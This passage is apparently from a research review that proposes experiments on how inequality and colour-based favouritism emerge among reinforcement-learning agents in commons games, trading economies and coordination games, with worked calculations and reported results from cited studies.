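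### Advantages that the designer assigns

In a separate run, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to patrol a small territory and drive the others out. It collected more apples than they did and kept the apple stock there healthy, while the unarmed agents exhausted the much larger area left to them. The pattern appeared across random seeds.

The run shows how exclusion leads to both a larger share and more careful harvesting. It isn't evidence that inequality arises among equal agents, because the researchers chose the winner in advance. Experimenters should keep such runs separate from those in which every agent has the same abilities.

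Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) also built inequality into the game in *Fairness over Equality*. In one version, five of ten independent Q-learners received 1.5 points per apple and the other five received 0.5. The agents with the smaller reward fired their beams more. In another version, five agents had a wider beam and removed rivals more effectively. The study reports average rewards, sustainability and peace for each type of agent, but no Gini coefficient.

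If all ten agents in the version with unequal rewards picked the same number of apples, the Gini coefficient of their points would still be 0.25 because of the reward rule alone. A study of this kind should therefore report the Gini coefficient of apples as well as of points, so that readers can see how much the agents' behaviour added to the inequality.

### Scarcity and the cost of conflict

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues had already studied what makes agents aggressive in a two-player apple-gathering game. In that game, an apple returns after a fixed time however many the players have eaten, so they can't destroy the stock. The experimenters set the level of scarcity, whereas agents in the commons game create it themselves.

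A player hit twice by the beam left the game for a set time. Leibo and colleagues varied this time, which they call the "conflict-cost", and the wait for a new apple. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples returned slowly, and also when removals lasted longer. The conflict-cost falls on the target, so raising it makes attacking more rewarding.

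Features of the learner mattered as well:

- **Patience.** Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, because firing pays off only after the rival has gone. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value, but with 0.9 it keeps only 7%. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.
- **Network size.** Agents with larger networks fired more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple.
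- **Stored experience.** Agents that learned from a larger store of past steps fired less. The researchers suggest that extra experience helps an agent to dodge more than it helps it to aim.

A control with a small network or a low discount factor could therefore stay peaceful in a task that rewards exclusion.

Two players can fight constantly and still finish with equal harvests, so aggression alone isn't a measure of inequality. When both players in this game were aggressive, they typically took turns removing each other, and each had some time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired, so the effect of scarcity on equality remains a prediction to test.

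### Later versions of the game

Melting Pot, the suite of test environments described earlier, includes three versions of the commons game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes their layouts and provides rebuilt versions that run at least 50 times faster. "Open" has no rooms. "Closed" has two rooms, each with a single entrance that one agent can defend. In "Partnership", each room has two entrances, so two agents must defend it together. The layouts differ in how easily agents can keep others out, which Perolat and colleagues varied in much the same way.

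The usual scores are averages, which don't show how the harvest was divided. When Leibo and colleagues tested learning algorithms on the Closed map in 2021, agents using one algorithm averaged 99.4 points in games among themselves, agents using another averaged 50.6, and random agents averaged 0.3. An average of 99.4 could mean that every agent did well or that a few controlled the rooms and took most of the harvest. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports average reward, on the Open map, where seven agents share six patches of apples.

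Territory games would suit the same test. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes Territory Inside Out, a Melting Pot environment in which agents start in a maze and claim walls by painting them in their own colours. Two hits remove an agent permanently. The 2017 results on removal time suggest that this should make attacks more attractive. An early winner could also keep its territory for the rest of the episode.

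Guo and colleagues report total reward and the number of apples left, but not equality. Their results for agents that each pursued their own reward are still informative, because the stock collapsed on all three maps.

| Map | Total reward, selfish agents | Total reward, fully shared rewards | Apples left, selfish agents | Apples left, fully shared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
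| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

The selfish agents show no sign of the recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed, even though agents in this version can also remove one another with a beam. The studies differ in learning algorithm, map and field of view. The agents in Guo and colleagues' main training curves also all share one network, so none could learn to guard a room before the others. Whatever the cause, an experimenter can't assume that conflict will let the stock recover.

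Walls did help when Guo and colleagues trained agents to value another agent's point at a quarter of their own. Total reward rose from 71 to 191 on the Closed map and from 69 to 136 on Partnership, but only from 67 to 70 on Open. Walls also limited the damage from a single selfish agent placed among cooperative ones. One such agent was enough to hurt everyone badly on the Open map, but on the Closed map, after stripping one room, it still had to find its way into the other.

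Two studies from 2026 use the rebuilt games and do report Gini coefficients, though not for purely selfish agents. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Seven agents with separate networks were all trained to maximise the group's total reward. Only two of them learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

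High inequality can therefore appear among agents that have no selfish aim. In that experiment, each agent received the same reward whoever picked an apple, so it had little reason to learn to harvest. When the researchers replaced the group's total reward with an objective that gives more weight to agents with low rewards, all seven agents harvested similar amounts and the group's total rose from about 40 apples to about 120.

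Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured total apples and the Gini coefficient in both the commons game and Cleanup. Their parameter α controls how much weight the worst-off agents receive. When α is 0, the objective is the group's total reward, and as α grows, the objective approaches the poorest agent's reward. Higher values of α generally gave more equal harvests. But every agent in the comparison trained on a group objective, so the study doesn't show how unequal selfish learners would become.

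None of these later studies repeats Perolat and colleagues' central comparison, which measured equality among selfish agents with separate networks when they faced different numbers of entrances. The faster software makes a replication practical. Guo and colleagues completed a billion steps of one of their simpler games within three hours.

### Agents that dislike inequality

An experimenter can also change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that economists use for human fairness. Each agent's reward becomes

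u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is the reward from the game, e_i is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older rewards count for less, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term, which the researchers compare to envy, penalises an agent for having less than others. The β term, which they compare to guilt, penalises it for having more. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

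Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 2 each. With those settings, each poorer agent loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points to envy, while the richer agent loses 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4 points to guilt.

In their version of the commons game, Harvest, the beam fined agents instead of removing them. A successful shot took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. One envious agent among five was enough to sustain the stock, because it fined agents that were pulling ahead. When the researchers delayed the envy penalty, the benefit disappeared, presumably because agents were no longer fined while they were overharvesting.

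Fines consumed much of what the group earned. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, where agents have to hold back, but worked well in Cleanup, where they have to contribute by cleaning the river. In groups of five agents with guilt, two cleaned regularly. Envy did not help in Cleanup.

Hughes and colleagues plot equality for Cleanup but not for Harvest. Their Harvest results therefore show that envy can protect a shared stock, but they don't show that it produces equal shares. Fines distort the Gini coefficient of points, so a replication should calculate the coefficient from the apples each agent collects.

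Aversion to inequality can also backfire when agents face different rewards. In experiments by Demir and colleagues, agents that earned 0.5 points per apple were penalised so constantly for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the agents with higher rewards took the remaining apples. Agents cooperated better when the researchers judged each agent against its own range of past rewards and weighted the penalty by agent type.

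These agents still learn without human text, but the designer has built a model of human fairness into their reward, so they belong in a separate condition alongside the selfish control. If the penalty removes a gap that selfish agents produce on the same map, the gap depended at least partly on what the agents were rewarded for.

### Running the test

The experimenter should first check that a single agent learns to avoid exhausting the stock. The full test then uses selfish agents with equal abilities and separate networks. The experimenter varies the following features, first one at a time and then in combination, to find which ones the inequality depends on.

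| Feature to vary | Settings | Result that would point to it as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of exclusion | No walls, three entrances, one entrance | Inequality rises as entrances close |
| Beam | Enabled, disabled, random removals | Inequality is high only when agents can aim |
| Abundance | Slow, normal and fast regrowth | Firing and inequality both rise with scarcity |
| Length of removal | Short, medium, long | Leaders hold regions more firmly after longer removals |
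| Resource asymmetry | Equal regions, one richer region | The early leader keeps its advantage only with a richer region |

Two combinations are especially useful. Including a richer region but no walls tests whether unequal resources can produce a lasting leader without exclusion. Moving the richer region to a different corner in each episode tests whether an agent leads because of skill or location. If the same agent keeps winning, it has probably learned something the others haven't, but if its lead disappears, that lead probably depended on having learned to hold one location.

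High inequality on a map with one entrance may come from exclusion or from some agents harvesting faster. Perolat and colleagues measured how widely each agent roamed, which can help distinguish the two because an agent that guards a region should cover less ground while collecting more. A more direct check is to freeze the leading agent's policy and place a rival either at the entrance to its region or in open ground at the same distance from the agent. If the leader fires much more often at the rival when it is at the entrance, the leader is probably defending the region.

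Training must also last long enough. In the original experiment, the recovery began after about 1,500 episodes, so an experimenter who stopped after 1,200 would have seen only the collapse and concluded that selfish learners destroy the commons.

A collapse can also make a failed run look fair. Suppose the apples run out early, when each of twelve agents has collected 10. The equality score is a perfect 1. In another run, one agent guards a rich region and collects 200 apples while the other eleven collect 40 each. The score falls to 0.77, but those eleven each have four times as many apples as anyone in the first run.

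Oin and colleagues encountered this problem in their simulation of shared pools. When every pool paid its members equally, cooperation ended and resources fell almost to zero. On three of the four types of network they tested, the Gini coefficient also approached 0, because everyone was equally poor. On the fourth, it approached 1, because a handful of agents held the little that remained. The researchers also add a small constant to the formula's denominator, which gives a group that owns nothing a Gini coefficient of 0 instead of zero divided by zero.

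Every equality score should appear next to the total harvest, the number of apples left and the average time at which agents collected apples. If the apples run out early and the agents collect less than random agents do on the same map, the experimenter should record a collapse and exclude the run's equality score from the comparison of maps. The experimenter should still report the number of collapsed runs on each map, because leaving it out would hide any effect of walls on whether the apples last.

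## Testing for inequality in a trading economy

Agents in the commons game could gather apples or remove rivals. Agents that trade can also profit from one another's work, which gives inequality more ways to arise. The best-known economy of this kind is Gather-Trade-Build, which Zheng and colleagues designed for the AI Economist. Without taxes it is very unequal, but its agents start with different abilities, so the result doesn't show that learning produced the inequality.

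### Gathering, trading and building

In Zheng and colleagues' 2021 version, the basic world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares. Water divides it into four connected quadrants, one with wood, one with stone, one with both and one with neither. An agent collects a unit of wood or stone by stepping on it, and the square then stays empty until more appears.

Agents trade through a central market. An agent can offer to buy or sell a unit of wood or stone for up to 10 coins, and the market matches offers automatically, however far apart the agents are. Building a house uses one unit each of wood and stone. The house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on building skill, and other agents can't walk through it.

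Building skills come from a capped Pareto distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues used four fixed skill levels, worth 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house.

Every action costs labour. Building a house costs 2.1 units, a step or a gathered resource costs 0.21, and a trade costs 0.05. An agent with C coins that has done L units of labour has the utility

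u = (C^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

and its reward at each step is the change in u. The parameter η, which is 0.23, gives money diminishing returns. An extra coin is worth about a third as much to an agent with 1,000 coins as to an agent with 10.

The agents' shared network receives each agent's skill and surroundings as inputs, so a skilled builder and an unskilled one can behave differently. Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually during training. Many actions require labour and few earn coins, so agents that faced the full labour costs from the start could learn to do nothing.

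### Gatherers, builders and taxes

The agents learned to specialise. In an example episode from the 2020 study, the two least skilled agents only gathered and sold materials, one wood and the other stone. The most skilled agent did little except build houses. The remaining agent built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling.

The payouts make these jobs profitable, although no rule assigned them. An agent that earns 11.3 coins from building a house can instead sell the wood and stone for 7 coins each, earning 14 coins without the labour of building. A buyer that earns 22.2 coins from building a house with them still makes a profit of 8.2 coins.

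Zheng and colleagues compared four tax systems: no tax, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and a tax that the planner learned. Agents shared the revenue equally. The untaxed market had the highest productivity, measured as the total number of coins, and the lowest equality. Compared with the untaxed market, the learned tax raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

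Taxes also affected inequality by changing how much the agents traded. In the 2021 experiments, a higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled agent to buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, even though their incomes were too low for that rate to apply. The gap between builders and gatherers therefore depends partly on how much the builders buy.

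### How much of the gap the designers supplied

Zheng and colleagues chose the skills and labour costs so that the incomes of trained agents would roughly match the shape of the US income distribution in 2018, so substantial inequality was part of the design. In the 2021 version, they also assigned starting places by skill. The most skilled agents started in the empty quadrant, which gave them an extra reason to buy materials instead of gathering them.

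If the four agents in the 2020 version had each built the same number of houses and never traded, the payouts alone would have given their coins a Gini coefficient of 0.14. The learned tax raised equality by 47%, and equality can't exceed 1, so equality in the untaxed market was at most 1/1.47, or 0.68. For four agents, that means the actual Gini coefficient was at least 0.24. The difference of at least 0.10 must have come from the agents' choices, their starting places or luck.

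A simpler economy from the 2021 study shows how choices can widen a gap. It has 100 agents, and each makes a single decision, which is how many hours l to work. An agent with skill ν earns ν coins per hour, so its income is z = νl. Without taxes, its utility is

u = νl − c l^δ

with c = 0.0005 and δ = 3.5. The second term is the cost of effort, which rises steeply with long hours. The agent should keep working until another hour costs as much as it earns:

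ν = cδ l^(δ − 1), so l = (ν/cδ)^(1/(δ − 1)) = (ν/0.00175)^0.4

Hours therefore grow as skill to the power 0.4. Income is skill times hours, so it grows as skill to the power 1.4. The table shows the result for the lowest and highest skills in the economy.

| | Lowest skill | Highest skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins per hour | 1.24 | 159.1 | 128 |
| Hours worked | 13.8 | 96.3 | 7 |
| Income | 17.1 | 15,315 | 894 |

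The designers made the most skilled agent 128 times as skilled as the least skilled. It also chooses to work seven times as long, so its income is about 894 times as high. When each agent works its best number of hours, the disutility of its effort equals the same share of its income, 1/3.5 or about 29%, so utilities also differ by a factor of 894.

If all the agents had the same skill, the formula would give them all the same income. The agents in this economy don't affect one another, so nothing else can create a gap, and learning only amplifies differences that already exist.

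This effect can persist in Gather-Trade-Build despite diminishing returns to money, because the labour penalty for the hundredth house is the same as for the first. In the one-step economy, each extra hour reduces utility more than the last, which holds back the agents that work longest. If materials never ran out and there were no time limit, the formula for u implies that an agent's preferred wealth in Gather-Trade-Build would grow as skill to the power 1/η (about 4.3), so an agent that earned twice as much per house would aim for about 20 times as many coins. Scarce materials and the 1,000-step limit keep the real gap far smaller, but skilled agents still have a strong incentive to keep building.

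### Economies of identical households

Two recent studies trained economies of identical agents and then made the agents different. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) simulates households that earn wages and own capital. Each period, a household decides what share of its money to spend, and the rest becomes capital, which earns a return. The household's reward is the logarithm of what it spends. All households share one network, which starts from random weights.

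In one experiment, 20 households were identical except for luck in finding work. In an example run, the Gini coefficient of their capital was 0.08 before training and 0.18 afterwards. Untrained households spent so much that none built up much capital. Once they had learned to save, differences in luck could accumulate as differences in capital.

The researchers then divided the households into three groups whose capital differed in productivity. With productivities of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the Gini coefficient was 0.33. Reducing the lowest productivity to 0 raised the coefficient to 0.61. Households that earned nothing on their capital learned to spend almost all their money at once, while those with the highest returns learned to spend very little.

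Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, rebuilt this economy in faster software and ran a larger test with 200 households. They tried 11 levels of difference between households in the productivity of capital, with ten seeds each. Identical households reached a Gini coefficient of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. As the differences grew, the coefficient rose to 0.72 and then levelled off.

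The households began each episode with between 10 and 70 units of capital, chosen at random. These starting amounts have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, so identical households ended up slightly less unequal than they began, even though richer households learned to spend a smaller share of their money.

The differences in productivity were much smaller than the resulting inequality in capital. At the level where the capital Gini reached 0.72, the productivity Gini was only about 0.22. Part of the increase would occur under any saving rule, because higher returns compound. The rest comes from what the households learned about saving. An experimenter could separate the two by making every household save the same fraction and measuring how much inequality remains.

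These results are the closest to an equal-skill test of Gather-Trade-Build, and they suggest that most of the inequality in such economies comes from differences built into the model. But the households don't trade with one another or compete for places on a map. They affect one another only through overall wages and returns, so no household can keep another away from a resource. They also share the same neural network, so none can get ahead by learning before the others.

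### Equal agents may not trade

Making the agents in Gather-Trade-Build equal could also remove much of their reason to trade. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) studied how trade begins among agents that start from random weights. They trained 16 agents with separate networks in Fruit Market, a world without money where ten agents at a time gather, swap and eat apples and bananas.

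The designers built two roles into the economy. Apple farmers always succeed when they try to harvest apples but have only a 5% chance of success on each attempt to harvest bananas. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite abilities and tastes. An apple farmer needs an average of 20 steps on a banana tree to harvest two bananas. If it finds a banana farmer willing to swap one for one, it can instead harvest two apples in a single step and trade them for two bananas. Eating those bananas gives it a reward of 16, compared with 2 for eating the apples.

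Even with so much to gain, the agents learned to trade only when the environment enforced exchanges. When they could only drop fruit or give it away, they did not learn to barter, because giving an apple away is a loss unless the other agent has already learned to give something back. Trade emerged when agents could post offers, such as one apple for two bananas, and the environment carried out matching offers as a single swap. Johanson and colleagues point out that property rights and other institutions similarly support trade in human societies.

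Once agents could trade, prices came to reflect how plentiful each fruit was nearby. Some agents then learned to carry fruit from places where it was cheap to places where it was expensive. No one had assigned them this merchant role, which could develop only after other agents had begun to trade at different prices.

Johanson and colleagues also considered a design without fixed roles. Identical agents would tire of eating the same fruit, and apples and bananas would grow in different areas, so every agent could gain from trade. They found that agents learn to gather both fruits themselves much more easily than they learn to trade. Relying on trade benefits an agent only if others also learn to trade.

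Equal agents in Gather-Trade-Build might do the same, with each collecting its own wood and stone. Trade is easier there, though, because the central market doesn't require agents to meet, and the shared network means that once two agents discover trade, all of them can use it. Giving each agent its own network would remove the second advantage. An equal-skill test should report how much the agents trade, because lower inequality could come from the equal skills or from the loss of separate jobs for gatherers and builders.

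### Rules that strengthen the winner

The rules of a game can also turn a small lead into a large one. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a game to produce the "Matthew effect", the tendency of the rich to get richer. Ten agents, which start with different sizes and speeds, chase three ghosts, and a new ghost appears whenever an agent eats one. Eating a ghost makes an agent larger and faster, up to a limit, so the next ghost is easier to catch.

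Jiang and Lu measured inequality with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0 when all agents have the same amount. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Agents | Ghosts eaten in total | Fewest by one agent | Most by one agent | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 1 | 22 | 0.93 |
| Selfish learners | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 |
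| Learners with a fairness reward | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 |

Learning made the selfish agents more than nine times as productive but left their relative inequality about the same as under random play. The result for random agents shows that the starting differences and the growth rule are enough to produce such inequality. Without that comparison, an experimenter who saw that one agent had eaten 202 ghosts and another had eaten 1 could easily conclude that the agents had learned to hoard.

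The inequality among selfish learners depends on their reward as well as on the rules. In the third group, an agent's reward was lower the further its own average was above or below the group's. Under the same rules, these agents shared the ghosts almost equally and ate slightly more in total.

An experimenter could separate the two supplied advantages by giving all agents the same starting size and speed, then turning off growth. Gather-Trade-Build has no growth rule, since building a house doesn't raise an agent's skill. The effect there would have to come from something the agents do, such as using houses to block access to wood.

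Another of Jiang and Lu's experiments shows that agents with equal abilities can get unequal results. Four identical agents with a shared network moved around a small grid with one valuable square. An agent earned 1 point for each step it spent on that square, and only one agent could stand there at a time. Among selfish learners, the most successful agent held the square for 88% of the episode on average, and the least successful never earned any points.

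The designers gave no agent more ability than the others, but only one agent could occupy a square, so the first to reach the square automatically kept the others out. It had no reason to leave. The square moved to a random place before each episode, so a different agent could get there first each time. The inequality may therefore disappear from totals over many episodes.

### Restoring one difference at a time

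If its agents had equal skills, Gather-Trade-Build could turn out like the economy of identical households, where the gap stayed small, or like the game with one valuable square, where one agent took nearly everything. The 2021 study partly tests this. On one map, only some of the ten agents could reach wood, and Zheng and colleagues varied which ones. Outcomes in the untaxed market differed between the versions, so access to resources matters. But skills were unequal in every version, so the test doesn't show what equal agents would do.

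A full comparison would start with equal agents and add one difference at a time, with taxes turned off throughout. Every agent in the equal conditions would earn 15.8 coins per house, to match the average payout in 2020. All agents should also have the same chance of finding extra wood or stone when they gather.

| Condition | Building skill | Starting places | Networks | What high or rising inequality would suggest |
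|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Equal | Equal | Shared | Luck, or agents defending an early lead |
| Separate learners | Equal | Equal | Separate | Some agents learned sooner or found a better-paid job |
| Place restored | Equal | Unequal | Shared | Access to materials creates a gap |
| Skill restored | Unequal | Equal | Shared | Payouts create a gap, which agents' choices may widen |
| Both restored | Unequal | Unequal | Shared | The two differences add up or reinforce each other |

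The starting places on the original map are unequal because its quadrants contain different materials. Shuffling the agents between episodes would equalize their opportunities in the long run, but one agent would still start each episode next to the wood. A symmetrical map, with the same materials near every starting place, would equalize opportunities within each episode too.

If equal agents with a shared network still became very unequal, the next step would be to let them walk through one another's houses. A fall in inequality would suggest that agents had been using houses to block one another's way. Closing the market would show whether trade widens the gap, by letting skilled agents build more, or narrows it, by moving some of their income to gatherers.

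If agents with unequal skills all built the same number of houses, their Gini coefficient would be 0.14 with the 2020 payouts. Any inequality above that baseline would have to come from differences in what the agents do or from luck.

As in the commons game, the experimenter should report total production with every Gini coefficient. Failed training can look like extreme inequality here, whereas in the commons game it can look like perfect equality. If four badly trained agents build only one house between them and never trade, the builder earns all the coins and the Gini coefficient is 0.75. The experimenter should also report labour, since an agent with few coins may have chosen to work less.

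Training time is no longer much of an obstacle. Montagnani and colleagues completed their 110 runs in about two hours. They note that EconoJax, a faster version of the AI Economist's world, trains 100 agents in 15 minutes, while the original software takes several days. If results in Gather-Trade-Build varied between seeds as much as theirs did, ten seeds per condition would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 in the Gini coefficient.

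## Testing for favouritism that comes from unequal contact

Unlike inequality, in-group favouritism can arise only if agents have visible labels. The simplest test is to give each agent one of two colours that don't affect reward, and vary how often agents of different colours meet. Köster and colleagues ran this test and found that agents learned to prefer their own colour, but that this preference faded as the agents gained experience with the other colour.

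The strength of this evidence depends on whether agents that chose their own colour recognised the other colour as a possible partner, and on how many independent training runs support each result.

### Red and blue agents in a coordination game

The population had eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own network. Eight agents at a time played a foraging game in which they picked up red, green and blue resources. An agent carrying a resource wore a headband that showed the others it was ready to interact. When one agent hit another with a short-range "interaction beam", the pair earned a reward. Both then froze for 16 steps and left the game for another 50.

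The reward was proportional to the dot product of what the two agents carried, which is calculated by multiplying their amounts of each resource and adding the results. The dot product is 25 if both agents carry five green items, and 0 if one carries five green items and the other five red ones. Agents therefore do best when their partners collect the same resource as they do. The agents' own colours don't enter the calculation.

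The agents learned on two game servers. The in-group server always drew its eight players from one colour. The mixed server drew players from both colours, in a ratio that the researchers varied from 8:0 (no contact) to 4:4. In the default setting of 6:2, an agent played about half its episodes on each server.

Agents had less contact with the other colour than these ratios suggest. On the mixed server at 6:2, an agent is in the majority three times out of four, and then two of its seven fellow players have the other colour. The rest of the time it is in the minority, and six do. The average is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3. On the in-group server there are none, so averaged across both servers, only 1.5 of its seven fellow players, or 21%, have the other colour. The table gives the same calculation for the other ratios, assuming that agents always divide their time equally between the servers.

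| Ratio on the mixed server | Other-colour players out of seven, mixed server | Other-colour share across both servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0 | 0% |
| 7:1 | 1.75 | 13% |
| 6:2 | 3 | 21% |
| 5:3 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 4:4 | 4 | 29% |

Even at 4:4, agents spent most of their time among their own colour, so a bias in that condition wouldn't show that equal contact produces favouritism.

### The two-choice probe

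Every 5 million training steps, the researchers froze copies of the agents and tested each copy separately in a small environment with resources and two stationary partners. One partner was red and the other blue, and both wore the headband. Their positions varied at random. A trial ended when the copy interacted with a partner, or after 1,000 steps.

An unbiased agent would choose each colour half the time. The researchers' bias score is 0 for such an agent and 0.5 for one that always chooses its own colour, so an agent that chooses its own colour in 75% of trials scores 0.25. They averaged the results of around 50 trials per agent for every 30 million steps of training. With 50 trials, an unbiased agent's share of own-colour choices typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points by chance. Averaging over six agents of the same colour reduces this to about 3 points.

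Agents of both colours chose their own colour more often. This bias was largest when agents of different colours never met, and it shrank as the mixed server included more agents of the other colour (F(4,50) = 600.3, P < 0.001). An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation among agents within each condition, and it would be around 1 if the ratio of colours made no difference.

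The bias declined during training in every condition with some contact. Köster and colleagues note that agents took longer to unlearn it than to learn it. Many label experiments with language models ask for only one allocation, as Chen points out, so they can't show such a rise and decline.

A bias can rise and then fall even if both colours are equally rewarding. Suppose a learner keeps one estimate for each colour, and both start at 0. Every meeting is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so after n meetings with a colour, its estimate is 1 − 0.9^n. The table shows what happens if one meeting in five is with the other colour.

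| Total meetings | Estimate for own colour | Estimate for other colour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gap grows quickly and closes slowly, even though the share of contact never changes. If the colours never meet, the estimate for the other colour stays at 0 and the gap remains. Real agents also choose their partners, so an early preference slows the learning that would remove it.

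The bias also shrank as the colours became more alike. The researchers tested this by repeating the series of ratios with two pairs of purples, one closer in shade than the other. The result fits the way neural networks apply what they learn about one image to similar ones.

### Sight without contact

In another version, a wall between the two colours blocked the interaction beam, but agents could see past it. The bias was very high at every ratio, so seeing the other colour was not enough to reduce it.

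People tend to like what is familiar, which psychologists call the "mere exposure effect". In the experiments that Köster and colleagues cite, volunteers came to like nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols just from seeing them repeatedly. Exposure had no such effect on the agents behind the wall. In the other versions, the agents' bias fell because of rewarded interaction.

The researchers also built a layout with eight cells. Seven had one starting place for a red agent and one for a blue agent, and the eighth had two for each colour. In this layout, agents mostly met agents of the other colour or nobody. The bias disappeared, except at 8:0, where red and blue agents never met.

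If agents preferred whichever colour they met most, those in the cells should have favoured the other colour. The lack of bias fits the calculation above better, because both estimates approach the same value once an agent has met enough partners of each colour. Probes from very early in training could show whether the agents briefly preferred the other colour before the estimates converged.

Köster and colleagues relate the decline in bias to the contact hypothesis, the idea that contact between human groups can reduce prejudice. Gordon Allport, whose statement of the hypothesis is quoted in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, added that contact works much better with institutional support and when it leads people to see common interests. Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and found that contact typically reduces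 prejudice. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) considered only experiments whose main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation across 41 experiments with 39,623 participants.

Contact therefore helps people much less than it helped the agents. The agents played under nearly ideal conditions, since they could not avoid each other permanently and meetings with either colour were equally rewarding. Shared goals may not explain why contact works in people. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found that contact experiments with common goals tended to have smaller effects, although this is only a correlation.

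The probe also measures which partner an agent approaches, but people can change whom they approach without changing their attitudes. In the experiments of *Learning from financial rewards and punishments* (2025), rewarding people for approaching an out-group made them less biased in whom they approached but left their biased impressions unchanged.

### Convention, recognition or preference

Agents might have preferred partners of their own colour because those partners were more rewarding. If red agents had settled on collecting green resources and blue agents on collecting red ones, a red agent would have earned more with other red agents. Choosing them would then be statistical discrimination, which *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* studies by making colour predict cooperation. To rule this out, Köster and colleagues repeated the whole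 series with only one kind of resource per episode. The two colours can't develop different conventions in those episodes, so any remaining bias must have another cause, which the researchers identify as familiarity.

Failure to recognise a partner is harder to rule out. At 8:0, a red agent's network never processed an image of a blue agent during training, so it may treat the blue figure in the probe as scenery. The agent would then choose red every time, because red is the only partner it recognises.

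Networks that learn from pixels often fail in this way. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that such policies can break down abruptly when irrelevant features of an image change. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), changing the colour of a table made a trained robot policy almost useless. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that colour changes barely affected agents given symbolic descriptions of objects instead of pixels.

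The wall experiment rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that agents were biased because they had never seen the other colour. They could see it across the wall, and their bias was still very high. But they may have learned to treat the other colour as background because it never led to a reward, so the experiment doesn't show that they recognised a potential partner and preferred another one.

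Conditions with some contact give better evidence of preference. In a further experiment at 7:1, described in the next subsection, agents learned to avoid one particular member of the other colour when meeting it was harmful enough. The probe offered two partners of the same colour, so an agent that treated all blue figures as part of the background would have had no reason to prefer either. At that level of contact, agents can evidently recognise partners of the other colour, at least by the time they have learned to tell them apart.

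The standard probe always offers one partner of each colour, so it can't separate the two explanations on its own. A few more trials with the same frozen agents could separate them.

| Trial | If the agent does not recognise the other colour | If it recognises both colours but prefers its own |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, of the other colour | It rarely interacts | It interacts about as often as with a lone partner of its own colour |
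| A partner of the other colour and a plain object | It chooses at random or ignores both | It chooses the partner |
| A partner of the other colour and one in a colour it has never seen | It treats both alike | It is more likely to choose the colour it has met |

The last trial is useful only for agents that have had some contact with the other colour, because at 8:0 both colours in it are new. For every trial, the experimenter should report how often the agent let the time run out, because a score based only on completed choices would hide a failure to recognise anyone.

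In the robot study, randomising the table's colour during training reduced the collapse. Training agents with partners in many colours would not settle the question here, because the agents would learn both to recognise partners of every colour and that those partners are rewarding. Either lesson could explain why the bias disappeared. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) offers a more suitable method, which is to change one visual property at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. An experimenter could recolour the partner's body but not the headband, and then do the reverse.

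### Own colour or familiar colour

In most of these experiments, an agent's own colour was also the one it had met most often. The same issue arises in a second experiment with from-scratch agents, which McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) describe in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*. They trained four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate virtual tanks. The fish were rewarded only for curiosity, meaning for encountering things they had failed to predict.

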